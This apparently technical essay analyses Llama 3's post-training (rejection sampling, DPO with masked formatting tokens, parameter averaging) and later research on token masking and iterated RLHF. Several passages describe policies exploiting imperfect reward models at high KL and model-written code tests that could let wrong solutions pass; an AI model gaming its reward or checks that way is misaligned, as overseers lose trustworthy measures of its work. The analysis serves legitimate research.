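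Meta's reason applies best to the 405-billion-parameter model. Scialom said that Meta used its largest model for annotation and trained the smaller models on the resulting data. Even the newest comparisons that the smaller models learned from therefore contained answers from a much stronger model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a general rule for the starting models but doesn't list them for each round. The natural reading is that Meta trained the reward model and the SFT model anew each round, so progress carried over through the data. In a course presentation, Lambert and Timbers likewise describe a loop in which the best models feed the next round.

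Two details support this reading. The same SFT learning rate and number of steps worked well across rounds, whereas a brief update of an already tuned model would probably have needed fewer steps. Since annotation began before pre-training ended, later rounds may well have had a newer pre-trained model to start from. One passage on code describes each round of fine-tuning as building on the previous one, but attributes this to the better synthetic data that each improved model generates.

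### Training the reward model

For both the reward model and DPO, Meta kept only pairs graded "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. Annotators are most likely to disagree on near-ties. DPO also doesn't account for how strong a preference was, and it gives every pair the same weight at the start of training.

Filtering out near-ties gives the reward model little training in fine distinctions, yet rejection sampling uses it to pick the best of up to 30 answers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and second best of 30 differ by only 0.43 standard deviations on average. Mixing up two answers that close does little harm, so it matters more that the reward model reliably rejects the bad ones.

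The loss is the same as for Llama 2, except that it no longer requires a larger gap between the two scores when annotators expressed a stronger preference. Meta dropped this requirement because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

A ranking of three answers contains three pairs: edited over chosen, edited over rejected, and chosen over rejected. The edited answer is especially informative because it often differs from the chosen one only in the part the annotator improved. This similarity could be a problem in DPO, where Razin and colleagues found that similar answers cause the most displacement. Meta describes the three-way rankings as training data for the reward model and doesn't say whether DPO also used the edited answers.

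To save computation, Meta put the prompt and all its answers into one sequence, in random order, instead of repeating the prompt for each answer. The average example has 1,042 tokens, with about 758 in the preceding conversation and 284 in the answer. For two answers, using one sequence therefore reduces the total from 2,084 tokens to 1,326, or by 36%. Meta calls this an approximation to scoring the answers separately, but found no loss of accuracy in its tests.

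### From sampled answers to SFT data

For each prompt from the annotation project, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers, usually from the best model of the previous round or the best one for a particular skill, and used the reward model to pick the best answer. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 30 is 2.04 above it, so tripling the number of samples adds half a standard deviation. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the KL divergence from the sampling model is 1.4 for 10 samples and 2.4 for 30. This is fairly light optimisation, so errors in the reward model are less likely to dominate.

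Later rounds also added system prompts that steered answers towards a suitable tone or format. For languages other than English, Meta at first drew sampling temperatures at random from 0.2 to 1. High temperatures made answers more creative but caused some to switch language for no reason, so the final round used a constant 0.6. Meta skipped rejection sampling for tool use because it brought no gains on the benchmarks.

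The human comparisons and the SFT data cover rather different ground:

| Category | Share of comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Exam-like questions | Not listed | 8.1% |
| Languages other than English | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Long documents | Not listed | 0.1% |

Reasoning, tools and code make up more than a third of the SFT examples but only about an eighth of the comparisons. Much of the feedback in these areas came from other sources, such as known answers to mathematics problems or the results of running a program.

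Most of the SFT data came from models, so Meta filtered it in several ways:

- **Quality.** An example counted as good if its reward-model score was in the top quarter, or if a Llama 3 model asked to grade it gave full marks.
- **Difficulty.** One measure counted the separate intentions in a prompt, and another was a Llama 3 model's rating on a three-point scale.
- **Duplicates.** Meta grouped similar conversations, sorted each group by quality times difficulty, and went down the list, keeping a conversation only if it was sufficiently different from those already kept.

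The two quality signals often disagreed. Meta reports that combining them gave the best recall, meaning that the filter missed the fewest good examples. This result is almost guaranteed, because a filter that accepts anything either signal accepts can never have lower recall than one signal alone. Meta doesn't report how many bad examples got through, which would be more useful to know.

Reward-model scores for different prompts may not be comparable, which is a further problem if Meta calculated the top quarter across all prompts. This could be one reason for the disagreement.

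For code, Meta had earlier Llama 3 models judge the rejection-sampled answers for correctness and style, and kept only those that passed both checks. This strict filter lowered benchmark performance, mainly because it removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

Other rules corrected the style of the data. In the early rounds, the data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, so Meta removed or changed the affected examples. It also limited the proportion of answers with overused phrases such as "I'm sorry".

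Repeated rounds can amplify a small bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of answers contain an emoji, that selection by the reward model doubles the odds that a kept answer contains one, and that each new model reproduces the proportion in its training data. After six rounds, 77% of answers would contain an emoji. Restarting from the pre-trained model doesn't prevent this, because the training data carries the bias from one round to the next.

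### When a model's own answers don't help

Meta's experiments with synthetic code show how important data selection is. The two smaller models improved considerably when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. But training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own generated data did not help and could make it worse.

The SFT gradient offers a plausible explanation. It averages to zero over a model's own samples, so imitating unselected samples gives no consistent direction for improvement, though each finite batch still pushes the model in a random direction. A smaller model learns something from a larger model's answers because they differ from its own, but the largest model needs outside information about which of its answers are good.

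Meta checked Llama 3's code by running it. Llama 3 wrote solutions to programming problems, and software checked them for errors in syntax and style. The model also wrote tests for each solution, which Meta ran in an isolated environment. When a solution failed, Meta gave the model the error messages and had it try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model corrected them. Only the conversations that passed every check, about a million in total, entered the dataset.

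These checks are weaker than an answer key because the model wrote the tests itself and, after a failure, could change either the code or the test. A wrong solution could pass if its test was wrong in the same way. Meta acknowledges that it did not ensure complete correctness, and it published no scores comparing the model with and without this data.

### DPO instead of PPO

Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. IFEval is a set of about 500 instructions that a program can check, such as "write more than 400 words". The first Llama 3 chat models, released in April 2024, had used both methods, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*.

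PPO requires more computation because it has to generate answers throughout training. At 16-bit precision, the largest model doesn't fit into the memory of a machine with eight H100 processors, so Meta needed two such machines just to generate answers. In Meta's rounds, sampling is a separate job that finishes before SFT begins, and better memory management more than doubled its speed.

The claim about quality is harder to assess because Meta published no scores for the PPO models and doesn't say how thoroughly it tuned them. The result is good evidence that DPO suited Meta's system in 2024, but not that DPO is better in general.

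Meta found that it could use only short conversations in DPO without harming the model's handling of long documents, provided the SFT model already handled those well. It suspected this was because DPO took fewer steps than SFT.

For safety training, Meta added pairs of answers to harmful requests and to harmless ones that resemble them. It found that the pairs worked especially well when the two answers were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that the vectors representing them had little in common. This fits Razin and colleagues' explanation of displacement, since orthogonal vectors score low on their similarity measure. But Meta doesn't say which embeddings it used, so its measure may differ from theirs.

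### Keeping DPO stable

Meta excluded formatting tokens in both answers from the DPO loss. It also added a likelihood term for the chosen answer to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.2.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says the likelihood term is meant to keep the chosen answers from becoming less likely and to preserve the desired format. The second purpose complements the mask, which removes the end-of-turn token from the preference loss. If the likelihood term covers every token of the chosen answer, it is the only term that still trains the model directly to produce the end-of-turn token at this stage.

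Meta doesn't state whether it averaged or summed the negative log-likelihood term over tokens. It probably averaged, since it describes the term as similar to that of Pang and colleagues, who averaged theirs. If so, the term has much less effect than the DPO loss at the start of training, and its coefficient relative to β is a fifth of theirs.

Another stabiliser works on the finished models. At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta trained several versions with different data or settings and averaged their parameters:

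θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

where each θ stands for all the parameters of one version. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than any of the originals. Averaging works best when the versions started from the same model and stayed fairly close to it, so that their shared improvements remain while some of their individual quirks cancel out. It also means that no single unlucky run determines what the next round inherits.

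The best evidence for averaging comes from Meta's experiments with image understanding. Meta trained versions of the model with different settings, ranked them, and averaged the best few, testing the averages to decide how many to include. The averaged models consistently beat the best single version. Meta doesn't report by how much, or whether the same was true of the text models.

In the image experiments, Meta also updated DPO's reference model every few steps, moving it part of the way towards the current policy as a moving average. Human evaluators preferred the results to those from a permanently frozen reference. Meta suggests that the model learned more from the data this way, which makes sense because a reference that follows the policy constrains it less.

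### What Meta did not publish

Meta mostly evaluated the finished models. In human comparisons, the largest one did about as well as an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results show that the whole procedure produced a competitive model, but pre-training, synthetic data and six rounds of tuning all contributed.

Meta doesn't report scores for the text model after each round, so readers can't tell whether the sixth round still helped much or whether most of the gain came in the first two. The closest evidence is a remark that, in the image experiments, DPO improved on its SFT starting point in human evaluations in every iteration. This supports running DPO within each round, but doesn't show how much each round improved on the previous one. Meta also gives the mix of comparisons only in percentages, without the number collected per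 round, so readers can't separate the effect of fresher data from that of more data.

Meta also did not publish an ablation, a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without one component, for either change to the DPO loss. Experiments by Pang and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of the likelihood term, though on different models and tasks. For the mask, Meta reports only that including formatting tokens in the loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. It gives no rates for these failures and hypothesizes that they occur because the loss pushes the likelihood of the same tokens up and down at once.

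## 2024 to 2026: leaving formatting tokens out of the preference loss

Meta left header and termination tokens out of the DPO loss for Llama 3 because including them could make answers repeat themselves at the end or break off abruptly. Meta suspected that both problems occurred because the loss pushes the likelihood of the same tokens both up and down.

A model that repeats itself gives the termination token too little probability once the answer is complete, and one that stops mid-answer gives it too much too early. Working through the loss shows that Meta's hypothesis can't be right for some headers and is incomplete for termination tokens.

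### The masked loss

Write aₜ for the gain in log-probability, relative to the reference model, of the token at position t. Ordinary DPO adds up the gains of all tokens in an answer. The masked version gives each token a weight wₜ, which is 0 for formatting tokens and 1 for everything else:

m = β [ Σₜ wₜ⁺ aₜ⁺ − Σₜ wₜ⁻ aₜ⁻ ]

loss = −log σ(m)

Suppose that, some way into training, the gains in the sky example are as follows (invented values):

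| Token | Weight | Gain, chosen answer | Gain, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| is | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| blue / green | 1 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
| Full stop | 1 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| End-of-turn token | 0 | −0.06 | −0.30 |

Without the mask, the gains add up to 0.06 for "It is blue." and −0.96 for "It is green.", so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.102. With the mask, they add up to 0.12 and −0.66, and the margin is 0.078. Almost a quarter of the unmasked margin therefore comes from the end-of-turn token, even though its probability has fallen in both answers, from 95% to 89% after "It is blue." and from 95% to 70% after "It is green."

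Masked tokens stay in the context for later positions, and their probabilities can still change because all token probabilities depend on the same parameters. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, which uses the same formula but masks a different set of tokens.

When training lowers the probability of a text token, it can also raise the probability of a termination token at the same position. Suppose that in the middle of a rejected answer the next word has a probability of 60% and the end-of-turn token 2%. If training halves the word's probability and the other tokens share the difference in proportion to their own probabilities, the end-of-turn token rises to 3.5%. The mask doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the word in the loss, so answers can still end abruptly.

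The mask also changes how much a pair influences training. If the text tokens contribute 2 to the margin m and the formatting tokens contribute 1, the factor σ(−m) is 0.05 without the mask and 0.12 with it, so the mask more than doubles the pair's influence.

Masking removes useful training signal when the better answer is better because of where it stops. Suppose the chosen answer is "It is blue" and the rejected answer stops after "It is". The terms for the two shared words cancel, so the only term left from the rejected answer is the one for its early end-of-turn token. If that token is masked, the loss still raises the probability of "blue" in the chosen answer but no longer directly penalises stopping early.

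### Headers cancel, termination tokens do not

Meta's format places the first assistant header in the prompt, outside the loss, but some training code might count it as part of the answer. The header would then follow the same prompt in both answers, so the model would give it the same probability in each. If its log-probability has fallen by 0.02, both sums include −0.02, which cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other.

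The difference is zero for any values of the parameters, so its gradient is zero too. The loss does push the header up and down at once, as the hypothesis describes, but the pushes are exactly equal and nothing moves. Masking this header makes no difference. (The exception is the variant of DPO that divides each sum by the number of tokens. For answers of 5 and 10 tokens, the two terms become −0.004 and −0.002, which no longer cancel.)

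Headers can also occur inside an answer, when the model sends a query to a tool before it replies. If the chosen answer looks up the weather in Paris and the rejected one looks it up in Rome, every later header follows different text, so its terms may not cancel. They will usually be small, however, because the gradient from a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1, and a header should be almost certain once the previous message has ended.

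Termination tokens follow different text in the two answers of nearly every pair. In a simplified model, the end-of-turn token has a score at the end of each answer. The score is the sum of a general tendency to stop after a finished sentence, which both answers share, and an adjustment for the particular text. The token's probability is p = σ(score). Raising the score by a small amount d raises log p by about (1 − p)d, so the same change in score changes log p more when p is lower.

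If p is 0.95 at the end of the chosen answer and 0.80 at the end of the rejected one (again invented values), lowering the general tendency by 0.1 lowers the two log-probabilities by about 0.005 and 0.020. The difference between them grows by 0.015, which reduces the loss, so training makes the model less likely to stop after any sentence. If the two probabilities are swapped, raising the general tendency reduces the loss. If they are equal, a small change in it has no effect on the loss.

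Opposing pushes are therefore harmless when they balance. Otherwise, the direction of the net push depends on which answers have the more predictable endings, which would explain how one cause could produce both of the faults Meta reported. Over thousands of pairs, the effect should mostly average out unless chosen and rejected endings differ systematically. Meta published no data on whether they did.

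### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a general account of such conflicts, which they call gradient entanglement. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected answer's log-probability. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

change in log π(y⁺ | x) = C (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

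change in log π(y⁻ | x) = C (g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

Here C is the step size times βσ(−m), and ‖g‖² is a gradient's squared length. The product g⁺ · g⁻ measures how far the two gradients overlap, that is, how much a parameter change that raises one answer also raises the other. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so the step always improves the margin or leaves it unchanged. The overlap determines what happens to each answer:

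| Size of the overlap | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than ‖g⁺‖² but smaller than ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than ‖g⁻‖² but smaller than ‖g⁺‖² | Rises further | Rises |

The simplified end-of-turn model has three parameters: a general tendency to end the turn and one adjustment for each answer. If the end-of-turn token has probability 0.95 after the chosen answer and 0.80 after the rejected one, the gradients are g⁺ = (0.05, 0.05, 0) and g⁻ = (0.20, 0, 0.20). Their squared lengths are 0.005 and 0.08, and their overlap is 0.01. The second row of the table therefore applies, and the token becomes less likely after both answers, by 0.005C and 0.07C respectively. If the probabilities are swapped, the third row applies and the token becomes more likely after both.

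When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, the probabilities of the whole preferred and rejected answers sometimes rose together and sometimes fell together. Both fell when the rejected answer had the larger gradient, which was often the case. Likelihood displacement is thus one of two effects that entanglement can have. The other, in which the rejected answer becomes more likely, could matter more for safety training, where the main aim may be to make a harmful answer rare.

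In simplified settings, they show that the gradients overlap more as the two answers share more tokens. They also show that the overlap can be large for the answers as a whole but small or negative at individual tokens. This is the general argument for masking the tokens on which the gradients coincide and keeping those that distinguish the answers. They propose a sparse token mask to do this. They also propose rescaling the gradients to equal length, because the overlap is then at most their squared length.

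### What DPO does to the end of an answer

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) directly measured the probability of stopping. They trained models for therapeutic conversations in Chinese with autistic children, and used preference pairs to discourage sycophancy, which here meant going along with a child's mistake or change of subject. They had GPT-4.1 make only the changes needed to turn a bad answer into a good one, or the reverse, so that the two answers in a pair would be mostly identical.

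When given a conversation followed by a complete reference answer, models trained with ordinary DPO, without a mask, were substantially less likely to end there than models trained with SFT alone. The probability of ending also stayed lower when the models continued for another 16 tokens. In the models' own replies, average length rose from 9.5 tokens after SFT to 17.8 after DPO, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13%.

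This result, from a different model and language, supports Meta's report of repeated endings and connects the repetition to a termination token that has become too unlikely. It doesn't establish that the token's own terms in the loss were responsible, since the loss terms for every other token also change the parameters. The chosen answers in the training data were also longer than the rejected ones (16.3 characters against 12.8), which alone could favour longer replies. Neither Meta nor Lai and colleagues report a proper test of the hypothesis, which would compare two models trained identically except for a mask on the termination token.

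### Whether the likelihood term trains the masked tokens

Meta doesn't list the tokens that its likelihood term covers. They presumably include the formatting tokens, because Meta says the term is meant to preserve the format.

The simplified model shows why the two changes might work well together. With β = 0.1, DPO without a mask initially pushes the general tendency to stop down with a strength of 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. A likelihood term averaged over 284 tokens, with Meta's coefficient of 0.2, pushes it up with a strength of 0.0007 × 0.05, or about 0.000035. That is some 200 times too weak to compensate. With the mask, the direct downward push is gone, so a weak upward push may be enough to keep the token in place. (If Meta summed the term over tokens instead, its push would be 0.01, enough to outweigh the DPO push even without a mask.)

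If the likelihood term also leaves out formatting tokens, the DPO stage doesn't directly train the model to produce them. The model's use of them then depends on what it learned during SFT and how much training on the other tokens changes that behavior.

### Endless replies in Meta's products

Meta later used a similar mask for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a fault in which the model kept repeating itself until it reached the limit on reply length. They took three measures against it:

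- They used the number of tokens in replies to find prompts that triggered the repetition.
- They masked end-of-turn tokens in DPO and in online DPO, a version that samples new answers during training and forms pairs from them.
- They penalised long replies during reinforcement learning.

The rate of endless replies in live traffic fell by 57.8%. This is the only production figure for a set of measures that includes the mask, and it is more relevant than a laboratory benchmark because it comes from real users' conversations. But Nie and colleagues give no separate figure for each measure. The drop could have come from three independent measures that each removed a quarter of the remaining cases, or from the length penalty alone. The length penalty is a strong candidate because it acts directly on the fault.

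Their mask covers only end-of-turn tokens, while Meta's mask for Llama 3 also covered headers. If the headers' contributions to the loss mostly cancel or are very small, the narrower mask should work about as well.

### Masks that cover ordinary words

If shared tokens cause the trouble, a wider mask might help more. Saini and colleagues masked the most frequent tokens in the training answers, including those unrelated to formatting. They masked every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the tokens in 4,000 preference pairs. For Llama 3, this gave about 50 types, including "the", "and", commas, line breaks and the asterisks used for bold type and lists in Markdown, a simple system for formatting text.

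In a separate count with the same threshold, the list for Llama 3 also included its end-of-text token, and the list for Qwen2.5 included its end-of-turn token. A termination token normally occurs once per answer, so it exceeds 0.2% only if answers average fewer than 500 tokens. For models that write long answers, a mask based on frequency would miss the tokens Meta was most concerned about. The published summary of the mask used in training lists no termination tokens, so it is unclear whether they were masked.

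Two checks support the idea that frequent tokens carry little information about preferences. First, the researchers cut answers down to their frequent tokens and had a reward model rank them. The rankings agreed with human choices 51.7% of the time, close to chance. Agreement was 61.4% when they removed the frequent tokens instead, and 67.8% for the complete answers. Second, masking frequent tokens made the chosen and rejected gradients less similar in direction at every checkpoint they measured. Under the conditions for entanglement, this makes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers less likely to rise or fall together, provided the difference in length between the gradients doesn't grow.

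For the main experiment, they sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The mask raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.3 and 1.6 points. They also tried other masks on the Llama model:

| Masked token types | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
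|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 50.4% |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.2% |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.1% |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.7% |
| About 50 at random | 50.2% |
| About 50 of medium frequency | 49.7% |
| About 50 of low frequency | 49.6% |

The last three rows are weak controls for testing whether frequency matters, because most token types are rare and masking 50 of them at random barely changes the loss. In a count on Qwen's tokens, random selections needed about 21,000 types on average to cover as much text as the 52 most frequent ones. A fairer control would train a model with a random mask of about 21,000 types. Saini and colleagues compared such masks only by counting tokens.

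Masking only the 25 most frequent types made the model worse than ordinary DPO, and masking 100 made it far worse. Those 25 are all among the 50 types whose masking helped, so if removing shared tokens simply reduced interference, masking them should have produced part of the gain. The best threshold was also chosen on a benchmark that was then used to measure the improvement, which tends to exaggerate it. A gain of about 3 points on two models is promising, but a developer would have to search for the right threshold and might easily make the model worse.

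Lai and colleagues tested an even wider mask, covering every token that the two answers share. Their own method, TD-DPO, is milder. In the rejected answer, it gives shared tokens a weight of 0.5 and differing tokens a weight of 2, and it leaves the chosen answer's weights at 1. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each of 182 replies avoided sycophancy:

| Training | Weight of shared tokens, chosen / rejected | Replies without sycophancy | Repeated four-token sequences |
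|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 / 1 | 86.81% | 4.13% |
| All shared tokens masked | 0 / 0 | 87.91% | 0.45% |
| TD-DPO | 1 / 0.5 | 92.31% | 0.33% |
| Both answers reweighted | 0.5 / 0.5 | 90.11% | 1.41% |
| Only the chosen answer reweighted | 0.5 / 1 | 80.77% | 5.28% |

The full mask scored 87.91%, compared with 92.31% for TD-DPO, and produced slightly more repetition. Lai and colleagues conclude that shared tokens are needed to anchor the model. But the full mask removed about nine tenths of the repetition seen with ordinary DPO and scored about the same. Its gap with TD-DPO is only 8 replies out of 182 and could partly be due to chance.

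TD-DPO's weights may also help explain its advantage. Tokens that both answers share before their first difference, such as an opening header, have the same context in both, so their effects cancel when their weights are equal. TD-DPO gives these tokens a weight of 1 in the chosen answer and 0.5 in the rejected one, which pushes their probability up at half the usual strength. This acts somewhat like a likelihood term for the shared opening. Reweighting only the chosen answer pushes their probability down instead, and reweighting both answers leaves no push.

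Repetition in the three reweighted versions rises from 0.33% with the upward push to 1.41% with no push and 5.28% with the downward push. The push can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary DPO and the full mask also leave no net push on these tokens but differ widely in repetition. Shared tokens after the first difference, which don't cancel in ordinary DPO, probably account for much of that gap.

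### When the mask is not enough

Termination tokens can also become too rare in training without preference pairs. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model assigns a probability to each of the student's tokens. Training then raises a token's probability if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it if the teacher gave it a lower one. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens about a mathematics problem, but limited students to 32,000 tokens or fewer during training. Such a teacher often gives a low probability to stopping where the student stops. The students' answers grew rapidly, and many hit the limit before they finished.

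The researchers masked the tokens that end the student's reasoning and its reply. This helped at first, but late in training the share of unfinished answers still rose sharply. There are no chosen and rejected answers here to conflict with each other, so the mask helps by preventing training from directly lowering the probability of the termination tokens. Training can still lower it indirectly, because when the student checks its work again and the teacher rates that continuation as likely, training raises the continuation's probability at the expense of the termination token.

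Without the mask, a KL penalty for moving away from the student's original model reduced the share of unfinished answers to nearly zero. The student Intern-S2-Preview scored 21.7 on ProofBench, a set of mathematical proof problems, before distillation. After distillation, it scored 38.1 with the mask alone, 38.5 with the KL penalty alone and 44.5 with both. The combination may work better because the mask removes the direct push against stopping, while the penalty limits how much training on the rest of the text indirectly changes the probabilities of the termination tokens.

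## 2025 to 2026: experiments on what each round should inherit

A new round can reuse the comparisons, reward models and policy from earlier rounds. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons and apparently restarted the policy from a pre-trained model, but it published no test of either choice. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested such choices on small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

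### Four simulated rounds

Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of annotators. This gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models they trained had 70 or 160 million. Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model picked the better one.
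2. A new reward model, always starting from the same base model, made five passes through its training comparisons.
3. The policy trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The researchers ran four rounds of each method, with eight random seeds for all but one configuration. Every 300 steps, they had the policy answer 2,000 unseen instructions and scored the answers with both the trained reward model and the gold model. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so even at a KL divergence of 200 the penalty reduced the reward by 0.02. This left the policies almost free to exploit the reward model, which makes the experiment closer to a stress test than to a careful production run.

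When the reward model trained on all comparisons and the policy restarted from the SFT model, the gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Wolf and colleagues relate this to a theory of models whose predictions change the data they later train on. The rounds have reached a stable point when retraining the reward model on the resulting policy's answers gives the same reward model again. Under certain conditions, each round shrinks the distance to that point by at least a fixed factor. If the factor were one half, four rounds would remove 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of the original distance, so gains would diminish even in the ideal case. But the theory requires small changes in the reward model to change the policy's answers only slightly, which PPO doesn't guarantee. It also requires a strongly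 convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

Average scores can hide errors on the few answers with the highest rewards, which matter most in PPO. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores. They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(r, g)

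Here r and r′ are scores from the trained reward model, g and g′ are gold scores, and the function k equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 for very different ones. The discrepancy is zero when the two distributions are identical. In every round, it rose again at high KL, and the rise was fastest in the first round.

This measure compares only the overall distributions of scores, so it can miss errors on individual answers. If the gold model scores two answers 1 and −1 and the trained model scores them −1 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the ranking is reversed. A low discrepancy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is accurate.

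### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of building the reward model's training data, restarting the policy from the SFT model each time:

| Data for the reward model | Comparisons in round four | Result in round four |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 1,000 new | Much better than round one |
| Equal sample from every batch | 1,000, about 250 per batch | Slightly better than the latest batch only |
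| All batches | 4,000 | Best, chiefly at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |

In round one, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. By round four, it stayed positive with all three methods, even at high KL. (Zero has no special meaning on a reward model's scale, so the difference between the curves matters more than the sign.)

The latest-batch result is the best evidence here that fresh data itself helps. Rounds one and four used the same number of comparisons, the same starting policy and the same amount of PPO, and differed mainly in which policy had written the answers. This configuration had only four seeds, but the collapse in round one was so severe that chance is unlikely to explain it.

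Keeping everything seems to help mostly because it provides more data. The equal sample has the same mixture of old and new answers as the full dataset but only a quarter as many comparisons, and training on it gave clearly worse results. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 probably helps much more than quadrupling a dataset of a million.

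Variety may also help a little. A policy that restarts from the SFT model first writes answers like those in the oldest batch, then answers like those in the newest. A reward model trained only on the newest batch has had no training on answers like the early ones, which could explain why the equal sample did slightly better. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample brought only a modest further gain.

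Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's answers, so their experiment can't show whether collecting four batches over four rounds is better than collecting one large batch at the start. Keeping all earlier comparisons also takes more computation, because the reward models train on a total of 10,000 comparisons over four rounds instead of 4,000.

### Combining old reward models

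Keeping the old reward models instead of retraining on the old data would avoid some of that cost. With r₁ to rₖ for the reward models so far, Wolf and colleagues compared using only the latest, rₖ, with three combinations:

ensemble: r(x, y) = [r₁(x, y) + … + rₖ(x, y)] / k

worst case: r(x, y) = the smallest of r₁(x, y), …, rₖ(x, y)

averaged weights: r(x, y) = the score from one model with the average parameters of all k

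Using the worst-case (lowest) score protects better against an early reward model's mistakes than averaging the ensemble's scores. Suppose that four reward models give an overlong answer scores of 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, with the 3.0 coming from the oldest model, which never learned that length can be excessive. They give a good answer 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The average ranks the overlong answer higher, 0.90 to 0.85, whereas the worst case ranks the good one higher, 0.7 to −0.1. But the worst case needs scores on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. A model whose scores are all 2 points lower could determine the minimum nearly every time.

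*WARM* (2024) had shown that averaging the weights of reward models works well within a single round. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues trained several reward models on the same comparisons of summaries, varying the data order, the training settings and the starting SFT checkpoint. A policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the language model that had labelled the training data. They wanted to avoid collecting new labels, which they consider effective but expensive.

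They also tested training with a quarter of the labels wrong. The averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did, and it did better on unfamiliar answers. In their simplified theory, an ensemble weights a feature of the text by the share p of models that have learned it, while averaging weights it by p². A feature that 90% of the models have learned therefore outweighs one that 20% have learned by 4.5 to 1 in an ensemble and by about 20 to 1 in an averaged model. Averaging thus suppresses features that only a few models have learned, including memorised errors.

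The same effect could be a disadvantage in repeated rounds. If only the newest of four reward models has learned to penalise overlong answers, the penalty has a weight of 1/4 in the ensemble and 1/16 in the averaged model, even though the new comparisons may have been collected to teach it.

Wolf and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern but don't test it directly. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither the ensemble nor weight averaging did significantly better than using the latest reward model alone, and neither matched training on all comparisons. Wolf and colleagues also initialised their models' scoring layers randomly, whereas Ramé and colleagues had started every model with the same scoring layer, trained beforehand to make averaging work better.

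With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, the ensemble and worst-case methods improved most, and by round four they performed nearly as well as training on all comparisons. This may be because a larger model learns more from its own batch, so an old model still gives useful scores in later rounds. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and running four reward models during PPO takes about four times the memory and computation of running one.

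### Where the policy starts

The policy can restart from the SFT model, continue from the last policy, or start somewhere in between. With θ_start and θ_end for the policy's parameters at the beginning and end of a round, the in-between option is

θ_start in round k = (1 − η) · θ_start in round k − 1 + η · θ_end in round k − 1

Setting η = 1 means continuing from the last policy. Suppose, as a simplification, that every round of training moves the parameters by one unit in the same direction:

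| Starting point | Distance from the SFT model at the start of round four | At the end of round four |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 1 |
| Interpolation, η = 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Last policy | 3 | 4 |

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) had used this interpolation in *WARP* to build each round on the one before. In every round they trained two policies against the same reward model, merged them, and moved 30% of the way from the round's starting point to the merged policy. They found that moving back towards the starting point reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward. This makes sense for small changes, because the reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved and KL in proportion to its square. Keeping 30% of the distance would then keep about 30% of the gain in reward but only 9% of the KL.

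They also merged the two policies by spherical interpolation, which preserves the size of the changes made in training. Those changes were nearly perpendicular, so a plain average of them would be only about 71% as long as each one, pulling the merged policy back towards its starting point. Spherical interpolation gave higher rewards than plain averaging.

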